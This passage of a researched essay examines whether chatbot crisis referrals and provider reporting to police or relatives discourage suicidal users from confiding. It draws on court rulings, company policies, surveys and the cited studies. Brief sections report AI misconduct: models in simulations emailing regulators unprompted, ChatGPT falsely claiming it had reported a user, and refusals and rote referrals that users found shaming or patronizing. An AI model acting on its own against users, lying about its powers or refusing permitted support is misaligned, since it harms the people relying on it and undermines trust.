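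People involved in a lawsuit face a similar risk. Altman acknowledged in a July 2025 podcast that a court could require OpenAI to produce users' most sensitive conversations, and argued that the law should protect them as it protects talks with a therapist or lawyer. US courts recognize privilege, a rule that lets people keep certain communications out of evidence. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the Supreme Court extended privilege to confidential talks with licensed psychotherapists, including clinical social workers. Chatbots are not licensed, so a patient who describes the same thoughts to her therapist and to ChatGPT can probably keep only the conversation with her therapist out of federal court.

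The first rulings on privilege and chatbots concerned legal advice, and they reached different results. In *United States v. Heppner*, in February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that prosecutors could use documents that a defendant in a fraud case had made with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. He reasoned that Claude was not a lawyer, that the defendant's lawyers had not told him to use it, and that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose conversations to the authorities. The reasoning about the privacy policy could also apply to someone who confides in a chatbot about her health. The same month, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to order a woman representing herself to hand over records of how she had used ChatGPT for her case. The judge regarded ChatGPT as a tool, not a person, so using it did not count as telling someone else. But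 the ruling relied on a protection for people preparing a lawsuit, which would not cover a conversation about wanting to die.

Even a deleted conversation may remain accessible to others. In May 2025, a court hearing The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had erased, although those users had no part in the dispute. The obligation to keep new chats ended that September.

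### What the law compels

US law plainly compels chatbot providers to report users on only one subject, the sexual abuse of children. Federal law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material when they find it, although it doesn't require them to look for it. OpenAI sends its reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which reviews them and forwards them to law enforcement. It sent 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. Several reports can concern the same user or the same material, so the number of people reported is lower. Still, OpenAI sends hundreds of times as many of these reports as voluntary referrals for violence.

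A legal duty to report suicidal users to the police would be a much greater change for the people discussed here. California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots signed in October 2025, is milder. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many of these referrals they made, without any information that identifies users.

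Governments can also pressure companies without passing a law. OpenAI's commitments after Tumbler Ridge were voluntary, but O'Leary wrote that Canadian ministers had asked for the direct contact with police. O'Leary also promised to keep strengthening the referral criteria with the government.

### Anthropic, Google and Character.AI

Other providers described different arrangements in what they published in 2025. Anthropic, which requires users of Claude to be adults, described a classifier that looks for signs of suicide risk in conversations and displays a banner with helplines. The banner refers users to crisis support without notifying anyone they know. But the company may keep conversations that its systems flag for breaking its rules for up to two years, and its privacy policy allows disclosure to the authorities, as Heppner found out.

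Google warned users of its Gemini chatbot not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Human reviewers read a sample of conversations to improve the product, and Google kept those conversations for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. Without a link to the account, a reviewer would find it harder to act against the user, but might still recognize someone who mentions her name or employer. The reviewer has little power over her, much like the stranger who watched participants talk to Ellie.

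Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, introduced a weekly email to parents in March 2025. It showed how long a teenager had spent on the service and with which characters, but not what they had discussed. In November, the company stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters. For a teenager who had been confiding in a character, losing it may have mattered more than the email.

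### Models that contact outsiders themselves

In all these cases, people at a company decide whether to tell someone, or at least set the rules. Recent tests raised the possibility that a model might decide for itself. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a document on the model's abilities and risks, describes simulated workplaces in which the model could send emails and had instructions to act boldly in line with its values. When it came across serious wrongdoing, it sometimes contacted outsiders without being asked. In one simulation, it found evidence that a drug company was falsifying clinical trial results, and emailed the US Food and Drug Administration.

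Models from several companies also reported a fictional drug maker in SnitchBench, a similar test built by the software developer Theo Browne, so Claude was not unusual in this. The models in these simulations were handling evidence of a crime against patients, not a person's secret about their own despair, and they needed both an email tool and a strong push to take initiative. An ordinary chat window offers neither, so the tests are weak evidence about what would happen to a person who tells a chatbot she is suicidal. They are more relevant to assistants that can already send messages from a user's own account.

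A chatbot can also claim powers it lacks. Winsome Marketing reports that ChatGPT falsely told a user it had reported their conversation to OpenAI for review. Steven Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the claim so convincing that he wondered whether ChatGPT had gained the ability since he left. Users therefore can't rely on a chatbot to tell them who will see what they disclose.

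## Does being referred to a crisis line make people stop confiding?

If people confide in chatbots because chatbots hold no power over them, a crisis referral should hardly change what they type, since it gives the chatbot no new power. Showing a helpline number does seem to drive few people away, though few call it. Refusing to discuss the crisis carries more risk. Some users have felt ashamed or watched after a refusal, and at least one moved to another chatbot.

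A chatbot can show a crisis line's number once and carry on with the conversation, keep urging the user to call after she has said no, refuse to go on discussing the subject, or offer to connect her to a person straight away. Suppose the patient with suicidal thoughts tells a chatbot about them. If it only shows a number, she can keep typing. If it refuses to continue, she can't confide in it even if she wants to, so we couldn't infer anything about her fears from her silence. If she accepts a connection to a person, she will be talking to someone who may be able to send the police to her door.

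Most research has tested chatbots rather than followed the people who use them. Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, found 29 papers up to the end of 2025, 20 of which only audited chatbots' replies. The evidence on users comes from search engine records, which show what people did, and from surveys and interviews, which show what people remember doing or say they would prefer. None of the studies discussed here compares what the same people disclosed before and after a referral.

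### A number on the screen

In 2017, Google displayed a helpline notice in Hong Kong and Taiwan when people searched for suicide-related terms, and Bing did not. In *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?*, Cheng and Yom-Tov (2019) compared the share of each search engine's users who later searched for the subject again. If the notice put people off, that share should have been lower for Google. In Hong Kong, 75.0 percent of Google users searched again, compared with 69.6 percent of Bing users. In Taiwan, the figures were 75.5 percent for Google and 80.1 percent for Bing.

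Neither difference was significant. But judging by the *p* values, the Taiwan comparison could have missed a change of several percentage points, and the Hong Kong comparison a much larger one. A search is also less personal than a confession to a chatbot. Still, these data record what people did, and they show no sign that people go quiet when they see a helpline number.

People also rarely call. For 16 days in 2019, researchers placed an ad for the US national suicide helpline next to Google searches about suicide. According to *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023), Google showed the ad 16,505 times, people clicked on it 664 times, and 101 calls followed. That is about one call for every 163 times the ad was shown. The rate per suicidal person may be higher, since one person can see the ad several times and not everyone who searches about suicide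 is suicidal.

Onie and colleagues ran a second campaign in Australia in 2022, with a website that offered personal stories and calming activities as well as helplines. People who searched for phrases expressing a wish to die clicked on 3.5 percent of the ads they saw, compared with 5.1 percent for people who searched for troubles such as debt or loneliness and 6.3 percent for people who searched for help. But once they reached the site, about 31 percent of those who had expressed a wish to die used it, for example by opening the list of services or staying for more than two minutes, compared with 22 percent of those who had searched for other troubles. People at higher risk seem more reluctant to follow a link but no less interested in what it leads to, although only 118 clicks came from this group.

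Chatbot users give a similar account. For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues collected written testimony from 53 US adults who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. None reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had consistently referred them to one. But 60 percent took some other positive step: 22 percent used a coping technique the chatbot had suggested, 20 percent sought professional care and 18 percent talked to a friend or relative. Another 16 percent went to sleep.

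The 53 people described what they did from memory, and only four described active suicidal thoughts, so many may not have seen a crisis line as meant for them. None reported calling, but if people called as rarely as they did after seeing the search ad, a survey of this size would find no callers about 72 percent of the time.

Ajmani and colleagues also interviewed 16 mental health experts, six clinicians and ten advocates. Several suggested smaller steps than a call to a stranger, such as asking the user whom they could go to for support the next day. Ajmani and colleagues conclude that many users are not yet ready to act on a referral, and that a chatbot should help them get ready by working out whom to contact and what to say.

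In a survey by Varadarajan and colleagues of people who use chatbots for emotional support, 89.1 percent had seen a chatbot suggest professional or crisis support, and 97.9 percent of those endorsed it. This is some evidence for the approach, though only of stated preference. The 97.9 percent may include people who answered "it depends", because the paper elsewhere reports outright approval of referrals and similar behaviors at 72 to 87 percent.

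The survey also asked what people did after talking to a chatbot. Those who had received more suggestions of professional help were not detectably more likely to have contacted a professional (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no link; 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86). Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were linked to contacting a trusted person (odds ratio 2.00, interval 1.34 to 3.49). These suggestions were also more strongly linked to contacting a professional than suggestions of professional help were.

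This may not mean that suggesting a friend works better, because a chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a sister if the user has said they get on well, and that user was more likely to call her anyway. The interval for professional help is also wide enough to include a useful effect.

### When the user says no

Since so few people call, many conversations continue after the first referral. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues tested what happens next in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. They ran 2,550 conversations on 17 chatbots from eight companies, with a scripted user who disclosed suicidal thoughts. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you". The user then changed the subject to medieval history.

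All the chatbots recommended outside help in every conversation, and in 99.7 percent of conversations they did so in the first reply. They differed widely in how often they repeated the recommendation after the user declined. On average, Gemini 3.7 Flash recommended help again after 9.94 of the ten refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 after 0.01. The table gives results for five of the 17 chatbots, and its last three columns cover only replies to a user who had just declined help.

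| Chatbot | Conversations with a referral even after ten refusals | Replies urging outside help | Replies offering to keep talking | Replies asking about safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.9% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 96.7% | 26.3% | 11.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 82.6% | 97.7% | 97.0% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 43.1% | 100.0% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

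A chatbot can keep recommending help without shutting down the conversation, as GPT-6 Sol did. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, a patient who wanted to go on confiding would get the same advice repeatedly and hardly any questions about how she is. With Claude Opus 5.5, she could easily go on confiding but would rarely hear about other help again unless the subject changed. The chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner also tended to present themselves as the user's source of support. When the scripted user declined help, Claude Opus 5 replied, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere."

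When users refused help, chatbots rarely asked why. Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help, 2 percent asked what stood in the way. A patient who fears being committed to hospital needs a different answer from one who can't afford a therapist or doesn't want to wake her husband, and repeating the crisis line's phone number doesn't help any of them.

The chatbots were more persistent when the disclosure was more serious. After the change of topic, they brought up help again in 68 percent of conversations in which the user had expressed an intent to act, compared with 40 percent of those in which the user had only wished to be dead. But in all five cases where Nepal and colleagues tested two versions of a chatbot, the newer version stopped bringing up help sooner. In OpenAI's two lines of models, persistence fell by about half.

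Nobody knows whether giving up sooner is worse. Nepal and colleagues' test involved no human users, so it can't show whether repeated urging makes people confide less. They also tested the models without the extra instructions and safety features that companies may add to their apps. The best evidence on how urging feels comes from one person who wrote to Ajmani and colleagues. That person "kept getting frustrated" because the chatbot mostly repeated that they should call a helpline, and went to sleep without calling.

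### When a chatbot won't go on

Outright refusals have drawn stronger reactions. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the 32 users had encountered a refusal, which Tang and colleagues define broadly enough to include a gentle change of subject.

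One man grew angry and sad when ChatGPT stopped discussing something with him, and felt he was "losing a friend". He later decided that it had been right to tell him to seek help, and added that he was lucky to live ten minutes from a hospital and crisis center. A woman said she felt shame the first time a chatbot told her it couldn't talk about something. Another user switched from ChatGPT to Gemini after her conversations about prayer set off refusals. She kept confiding in Gemini, so a study of ChatGPT alone would have wrongly suggested that she had stopped confiding in chatbots.

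The reaction most relevant to a listener's power came from a man who had mentioned that alcohol made him more tired as he got older. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should see a doctor. He found this patronizing, and it made him wonder what "they're gonna use the information for". The refusal gave the company no new power, but it reminded him that the chatbot belonged to someone, and he no longer felt that it was on his side.

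These are the memories of a few volunteers, and many of the refusals had nothing to do with suicide. When Tang and colleagues asked the larger group to rate examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), users' ratings averaged 3.64 and professionals' 4.07, both close to neutral. Both groups expected the long-term effects to be better than the immediate ones. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal can isolate a distressed person and so increase the danger it was meant to reduce. This is plausible, but the paper is conceptual and presents no new data.

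A chatbot can also discourage people from saying more without refusing anything. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues asked 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an openly published language model. Each client disclosed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt, one per message. After each reply, the therapist noted whether the model had invited the client to say more about the problem.

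The model gave an invitation in only 14 percent of 829 replies, and invitations became rarer as the conversation went on. If the seventh message was about self-injury, the estimated probability of an invitation was 0.8 percent, about a sixth of the estimate for a first message on the same subject. The model still nearly always expressed empathy, and it acknowledged the risk more often as disclosures accumulated.

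*An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk*, a summary from Sentio University, where several of the researchers work, compares this to closing the door, which is too strong because the model kept answering and the client could always write more. Every message added one risk factor, so the study can't separate the effect of greater risk from that of a longer conversation. The therapists' task was to keep disclosing regardless of the model's replies, and a real client might have stopped.

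OLMo-2-32b is also a weak guide to the chatbots most people use now. In the 2026 test by Nepal and colleagues, all but the three most persistent chatbots offered to keep talking in at least 82 percent of their replies after a refusal. But the scripted user, unlike the fictional clients, had practically asked them to.

### An offer to connect the user to a person

Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to rank six possible replies to a user who is thinking about suicide and partly wants to act on it. The highest-ranked reply acknowledged what the user had said and then showed standard crisis resources. Showing the resources immediately ranked lower. Participants were divided over connecting the user to a person at once, which 21.8 percent ranked first and 24.8 percent ranked last. Random ranking would have put each figure at about 17 percent.

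Varadarajan and colleagues divided the six replies into three that engaged with the user and three that offered resources or a handover to a person. To see who favored outside help, they subtracted each participant's average rank for the second group from their average rank for the first. First place counts as 1 and last place as 6, so a positive score means that the participant preferred resources or a handover. Scores range from +3, for someone who put those replies in the top three places, to −3, for someone who put them in the bottom three.

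The two average ranks always add up to 7, so they can be worked out from the score.

| Participants | Score | Average rank of resources or handover | Average rank of engaging replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suicidal thoughts in the past year | +1.30 | 2.85 | 4.15 |
| Suicidal thoughts in the past year | +0.54 | 3.23 | 3.77 |
| Two or more signs of risk | +0.07 | 3.47 | 3.54 |

The people most likely to receive a crisis referral were the least keen on it, but their views were almost evenly balanced for and against. The score combines a crisis line number on the screen with a live handover, so we can't tell which they liked less. They were also ranking replies to an imagined message, and their rankings may not match what they would want or do in a real crisis.

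Fear of what a crisis line might do could explain some of this reluctance. Tang and colleagues note that US crisis line staff who believe a caller is in imminent danger may trace the caller's location and send the police, even without the caller's consent. One woman they interviewed avoided 988, the national crisis line, because it had once checked where she was. She also worried about police turning up for a "welfare check" on someone who didn't need one.

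When a chatbot refers a user to 988, it directs her to a listener with far more power than it has. If that power worries her, she will ignore the number and may keep confiding in the chatbot. A live handover is harder to ignore, because she would have to trust that the person joining the conversation can't already see her name, her location and everything she has typed.

### What happens to people who call

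Most people who contact a crisis line seem to feel better afterward. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* (Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of easily accessible help for suicidal adults, 16 of them on phone or text support. These services consistently reduced distress and suicidal thoughts, except for an online forum where users supported one another.

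In one of the more careful studies, independent raters compared the beginning and end of 647 calls to the US Veterans Crisis Line. By the end, callers were less distressed, and their suicidal thoughts had eased and become less urgent. But people tend to call when they feel worst, so some would have calmed down without a call. A study of 1,507 calls to the US national helpline partly addresses this problem by comparing two groups of callers. Those whose counselor had received a particular training in suicide intervention ended the call less suicidal and more hopeful than the rest. Both groups had time to calm down, so the counselors' skill probably made a difference.

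Much less is known about lasting effects, because most of the studies measured how people felt during or soon after the contact. Spahn and colleagues also did not formally assess the studies' quality. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, an earlier systematic review, found only two randomized trials.

That review also describes 654 callers whom crisis line staff referred to health care. About 42 percent had followed through when researchers telephoned them, on average two weeks later. That is far more than the 0.6 percent of ad views that led to a call, but these people had already sought help and talked to someone about where to go next. Among callers already in treatment, 77 percent followed through, compared with 26 percent of the others. A referral seems to work best for people who already have a professional to go back to.

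### Laws that require a referral

California's SB 243 has required companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services since January 2026. New York has had a similar requirement for AI companions since November 2025. Illinois instead prohibited AI from providing mental health services in August 2025. If companies comply with these laws by making their chatbots avoid the subject altogether, users may get more of the refusals that upset the people Tang and colleagues interviewed.

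Nepal and colleagues note that current laws don't specify what a chatbot should do when the user declines a referral. All 17 chatbots they tested gave a referral in every conversation, so Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 would both satisfy a rule that requires only a referral, although they did nearly opposite things afterwards.

Tang and colleagues worry that such laws encourage standard messages that protect the company but aren't tailored to the user. California's annual reports on the number of referrals could make this worse. A chatbot that shows the same crisis line number ten times to a user who never calls it might look more diligent in those reports than one that shows it once and helps her call her sister.

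## Does the prospect of being reported make people stop confiding?

The prospect of being reported probably stops a good many people from confiding, but nobody seems to have measured this with a chatbot. The best evidence concerns doctors, therapists and others who may have to report what they hear. Many people keep things from them for fear of a report, though some still confide after hearing exactly what the listener would pass on. Reporting can therefore help some people and deprive others of a confidant, and the balance depends partly on how often the reports are mistaken.

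### The missing experiment

No one appears to have published an experiment testing whether the prospect of being reported makes people confide less in chatbots. Researchers could tell some users, chosen at random, that the provider may alert a relative or the police, tell the others nothing, and compare what the two groups disclose. In *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) suspect that people who need help may say less if they can't tell what leads to a police referral. But they describe their evidence as analogical, and they leave it to future surveys to find out whether people who know about referrals hold back.

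Their analogies come from government surveillance. After Edward Snowden's revelations, views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell, and people made fewer searches that they thought might interest the authorities. This shows that people act differently online when they think the state is watching. But someone who hides her suicidal thoughts from a chatbot may have nobody else to tell, whereas a reader who avoids a Wikipedia article can usually learn about the subject elsewhere.

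Users would also find it hard to work out what might get them reported. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from six US companies and found that none disclosed which facts determine whether a conversation is referred to the police. Only OpenAI limited such referrals to risks to other people. The other five companies' documents don't rule out sending the police a conversation about self-harm.

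Users may learn more from news reports than from the policies. In September 2026, Florida authorities arrested a woman who had told Claude she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic had detected the messages and contacted the authorities. The woman said she had used Claude as a diary. People who read about her case may become more careful about what they confide, even if they only want to talk about their own despair.

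Several studies come close to testing whether the prospect of being reported makes people disclose less, but none tests it directly. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, had 768 students read one of four descriptions of a university chatbot. Adding a short promise to protect personal data made students much more confident of their privacy (*d* = 0.91), but they didn't measure disclosure, and none of the descriptions mentioned reporting. In *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*, the consent form told participants that staff would review their chats. Everyone received the same form, so the trial can't show what difference the notice made.

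Fear of being reported doesn't always stop people from confiding. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), some participants feared that the government could subpoena their conversations about abortion or that the chatbot would flag them. Participants still shared sensitive details of their sexual and reproductive health.

Stacey Freedenthal, a social worker who specializes in suicide, predicts in Speaking of Suicide's *Suicide, Secrecy, and ChatGPT* (2025) that "far fewer suicidal people will confide" in ChatGPT if it starts notifying others. One reader, who had once hidden suicidal thoughts from his psychiatrist, agreed and said he would switch to a more private chatbot or run one on his own computer. If many people did the same, OpenAI would see fewer disclosures even though people were confiding as much as before, perhaps in software with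 fewer safeguards.

### A psychiatrist joins the conversation

An experiment in Lee's *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (2021) comes closest to testing this with a chatbot. For four weeks, 47 university students in Japan chatted every day with a chatbot that asked about their mood and, every other day, about sensitive subjects such as family and depression. After three weeks, the chatbot introduced a psychiatrist and asked the students to share their earlier answers with him. They could edit an answer first or refuse to share it.

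The students shared about 92 percent of their answers. Raters found no significant change in how much the students revealed, either in the answers they passed on or in their journal entries. But some students cut out the most personal parts. One had told the chatbot at length how a professor had threatened and exhausted him. In the version for the psychiatrist, he said only that he had experienced academic harassment and had reported it.

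Lee had divided the students among three chatbots that revealed different amounts about themselves. Students trimmed 19 percent of their answers if their chatbot had revealed nothing, compared with 6 percent if it had revealed a lot. Those who used the most open chatbot also trusted the psychiatrist more. A user who feels close to a chatbot may therefore also trust whoever it brings in.

This is weak evidence about reporting, because the students controlled what the psychiatrist saw and he had no stated power to act against their wishes. Lee also excluded people with high levels of distress. The students had known from the start that the research team would see everything. Yet one said she "disclosed a lot of secrets" because she thought the conversation was only between her and the chatbot, so it is apparently easy to forget that someone can read a conversation until that person is identified.

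### Three promises to teenagers

Teenagers may avoid care if they expect the doctor to tell their parents. In a survey of high school students, *Confidentiality in health care* (1993), 86 percent of those with a regular source of care said they would see their usual doctor about a physical illness. Only 57 percent said they would go there with questions about pregnancy, AIDS or substance abuse that they wanted to keep private.

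In *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997), Ford and colleagues tested whether promising confidentiality makes teenagers more willing to confide. Their randomized trial included 562 students at three suburban California high schools. Each student listened to a recording of a visit to a doctor who promised complete confidentiality, promised conditional confidentiality (keeping secrets except in stated circumstances, such as danger to life), or didn't mention confidentiality. Students then answered an anonymous questionnaire about how they would behave with that doctor.

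Of the students who heard either promise, 46.5 percent were willing to disclose sensitive information about sexuality, substance use and mental health, compared with 39 percent of those who heard neither. The study's abstract reports separate results for each promise only on whether students would go back to the doctor.

| What the doctor said about confidentiality | Students willing to return |
|---|---|
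| Nothing | 53% (93 of 175) |
| Conditional promise | 62% (122 of 196) |
| Unconditional promise | 72% (137 of 190) |

Adding an exception to the promise lowered the figure by about ten percentage points, but it was still about nine points higher than with no promise. Each difference has a margin of error of roughly ten points when calculated from the raw counts, so the advantage over no promise could be due to chance. In their own analysis, Ford and colleagues found that the difference between the two promises was statistically significant (*p* = 0.001).

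The students were imagining a visit, and most of them probably had nothing to say that would have triggered the exception. A teenager who is thinking about suicide has more reason to pay attention to the exception. The trial therefore suggests that an exception need not deter teenagers in general, but it is weak evidence of how the exception affects the few it is meant for.

### What clients hide from therapists

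Therapists can have a client admitted to hospital against her will, and many clients keep quiet for that reason. For *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2020), Matthew Blanchard and Barry Farber asked 66 psychotherapy clients who had concealed suicidal thoughts from their therapist to explain why in short essays. Seventy percent feared unwanted practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalization. Shame and embarrassment mattered too, but less. Many expected to be hospitalized if they disclosed even mild suicidal thoughts.

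Blanchard and Farber also asked clients what their therapist could do to help them be more honest. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the therapist reduced or controlled the threat of hospitalization. Blanchard's earlier thesis, *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy*, reports similar results for 107 clients, though the two samples probably overlap. Many of those clients wanted to know how likely hospitalization was. Only a quarter thought hiding their suicidal thoughts had hurt their progress in therapy.

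Many therapy patients conceal suicidal thoughts from their therapists. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy cites work by Blanchard and Farber in which 31 percent of patients had lied to or misled their therapist about suicidal thoughts at least once. Life in Mind's *Non-disclosing youth* describes a survey of 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had been in therapy and had had suicidal thoughts. Of these, 39 percent had never told their clinician about the thoughts.

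Fear of hospital isn't the main reason people hide suicidal thoughts everywhere. In *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians* (2025), Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues surveyed 6,770 adults in 12 countries who had thought about suicide. The share who had hidden this from a clinician ranged from 7.2 percent in Taiwan to 48.2 percent in the United States. The most common kind of reason, at 35.6 percent, was "negative internal experiences", which presumably include feelings such as shame. A promise not to call anyone would do little to help people who can't bear to talk about their suicidal thoughts.

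The clients in Blanchard and Farber's study were also explaining their own behavior after the fact, and some may have found it easier to blame the hospital than to admit to shame. But nearly half of them set a condition for disclosing more that concerned what the therapist could do to them, and a kinder or less judgmental therapist would not have met it.

### When the law makes listeners report

Many US states have mandatory reporting laws that require health care workers to report injuries from domestic violence to the authorities, and 18 states require every adult to report suspected child abuse or neglect. The child abuse rules can cover children who witness violence between their parents, so a mother who confides in a friend may set off an investigation of her family.

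Lippy, Jumarali and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence*, analyzed a survey of 2,462 adults who contacted the National Domestic Violence Hotline by online chat in spring 2015. Thirty-five percent had avoided asking at least one person for help because they feared the law would require that person to report them. Among the 718 who answered the open-ended questions, 19.4 percent had asked nobody for help for this reason. Youth Today's *Domestic Violence Survivors Say Mandatory Reporting Laws Made Their Lives Worse* (2017), an opinion column, gives a figure of 48 percent for survivors under 18.

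These answers are unusually good evidence that a listener's power matters. Survivors most often avoided confiding in a relative or friend, who might well have been sympathetic. The question was specifically about the fear of a legally required report, so people who kept quiet out of embarrassment had no reason to say yes. Survivors feared that their partner would go to jail, often because he might retaliate or because they depended on his income. Many women feared losing their children.

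Listeners had warned 341 survivors that they would have to report what they heard, and 60.7 percent of those survivors changed what they shared. Nearly a third of those who changed their account withheld or misrepresented what had happened, and 22.7 percent stopped seeking help from that listener or altogether. Only 2.5 percent told everything in order to trigger a report.

The reports often went badly. About 8 percent of the survivors, or roughly 190 people, said that someone they had asked for help had reported them. Of these, 51.2 percent said the report made things much worse, and 1.8 percent said it made things much better. Some described a partner who became more violent after the police came.

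The survey missed people who were too afraid to contact even an anonymous hotline, so it may understate how many people the laws silence. It also probably makes reports look worse than they are, because people whose partners left for good after a report would have had less need to contact the hotline. The survey had no comparison group of similar people in places without such laws.

People can support a reporting rule and still avoid anyone who has to follow it. Lippy and colleagues describe a 2018 study by Jordan and Pritchard in which only a small percentage of survivors opposed mandatory reporting outright. Yet nearly two in five would have been less likely to go to a domestic violence shelter if they had known it would report them.

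### People who speak up anyway

Almost 40 percent of the survivors who received a warning did not change what they said. Among the psychiatric outpatients in New York described earlier, more disclosed suicidal intent to a research assistant than to their clinician, even though the assistants had said what they would pass on. The warning evidently didn't stop these patients either, though we can't tell how many more would have spoken up without it.

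The National Guard study gives a better idea of how much the prospect of being reported reduces disclosure. About a third fewer soldiers reported suicidal thoughts when their answers could lead to a referral.

Explaining the limits of confidentiality may make people more or less willing to confide, depending on what they believed beforehand. Blanchard and Farber's clients thought a therapist would send them to hospital for mild suicidal thoughts, so an accurate account of the rules could have reassured them. A chatbot user who thinks nobody can read her messages would learn from a similar explanation that she is less safe than she thought. Studies of therapy may therefore understate how much a chatbot's warning would discourage people from confiding.

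### How much silence would cancel the benefit?

A simple calculation shows how many people a reporting policy can deter from confiding before it does more harm than good. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured them for a chatbot.

Suppose that confiding in the chatbot is worth *b* to each person who does it. The provider reports a share *r* of those who confide, and each report brings an average net benefit of *h*, after subtracting any harm. If everyone goes on confiding, the average benefit per person rises from *b* to *b* + *rh*. But if a share *s* falls silent, only 1 − *s* of the original group receives anything. Reporting therefore helps overall only if

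(1 − *s*)(*b* + *rh*) > *b*,

which rearranges to

*s* < *rh* / (*b* + *rh*).

If *b* is 1, the provider reports 5 percent of those who confide (*r* = 0.05), and a report does ten times as much good as confiding (*h* = 10), the limit is 0.5 / 1.5, or one third. With 100 people, the total benefit without reporting is 100. With reporting, it would be 150 if everyone stayed and would fall back to 100 if a third left. If a report does twice as much good as confiding (*h* = 2), the limit is 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9 percent.

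The drop of about a third among the National Guard soldiers would equal the allowance in the first case and far exceed it in the second. But those soldiers faced a referral to military mental health staff, so we can't assume chatbot users would react the same way.

*h* is the hardest value to guess. A report that saves a life could be worth thousands of times as much as one conversation, while a report like those described by the survivors in Lippy and colleagues' study does harm. If the average is zero or below, reporting doesn't justify deterring anyone from confiding, because it would do no good even if everybody kept confiding. For threats of violence, *h* also has to include the effect on potential victims, who mattered most in Tumbler Ridge.

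The value of confiding is uncertain too. Varadarajan and colleagues found that chatbot users with recent suicidal thoughts reported more harmful experiences than other users, including reliance on the chatbot and responses that facilitated harm. If confiding does them less good, reporting could still be worthwhile even if more of them stopped confiding. The formula also assumes that people who fall silent lose the entire benefit, which is too pessimistic for anyone who tells a friend or moves to another chatbot instead.

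### When those at highest risk leave first

The formula so far assumes that everyone is equally likely to stop confiding. But the people the provider would report have the most reason to fear a report. If they stop first, the policy won't reach the people it was meant to help, while everyone else who stops still loses a confidant.

Let *q* be the share of would-be reported people who fall silent. The provider can then report only *r*(1 − *q*) of the original group. The gain from these reports has to exceed what all the silent people lose, which is *sb*, so the limit becomes

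*s* < *r*(1 − *q*)*h* / *b*.

With the same illustrative numbers as before, the limits on total silence are as follows.

| Would-be reported people who fall silent | Limit if *h* = 10 | Limit if *h* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same share as everyone else | 33% | 9% |
| Half | 25% | 5% |
| Four in five | 10% | None |
| All | None | None |

"None" means that reporting does net harm even if the only people who stop confiding are those who would be reported. If the provider would report five of 100 people and four of those five stop confiding, the one remaining report adds 2 units of benefit when *h* is 2, but the four who stopped lose 4 units in total.

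Some evidence suggests that people at high risk of suicide hide their suicidal thoughts. For *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation*, researchers interviewed patients who had denied suicidal thoughts on a health questionnaire and then attempted suicide within 60 days. One reason for not disclosing such thoughts was fear of what would happen next, according to Psychiatric News' *Study Examines Why Patients May Not Discuss Suicidal Thoughts During Doctor Visits* (2018). Some of those patients may have had no such thoughts when they filled in the questionnaire.

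People can also change their answer quickly when the listener changes. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* describes a study in which nearly 60 percent of those who reported suicidal thoughts on an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Suicidal thoughts come and go, so not all of these people were hiding something.

Nobody knows whether people at high risk would leave a chatbot faster than other users would. Blanchard and Farber's clients feared hospitalization even for mild suicidal thoughts, which suggests that a reporting policy could also drive away many people the provider would never report. Some people in great danger want somebody to step in. They would stay, and a report might do them more good than average.

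### Most alarms would be false

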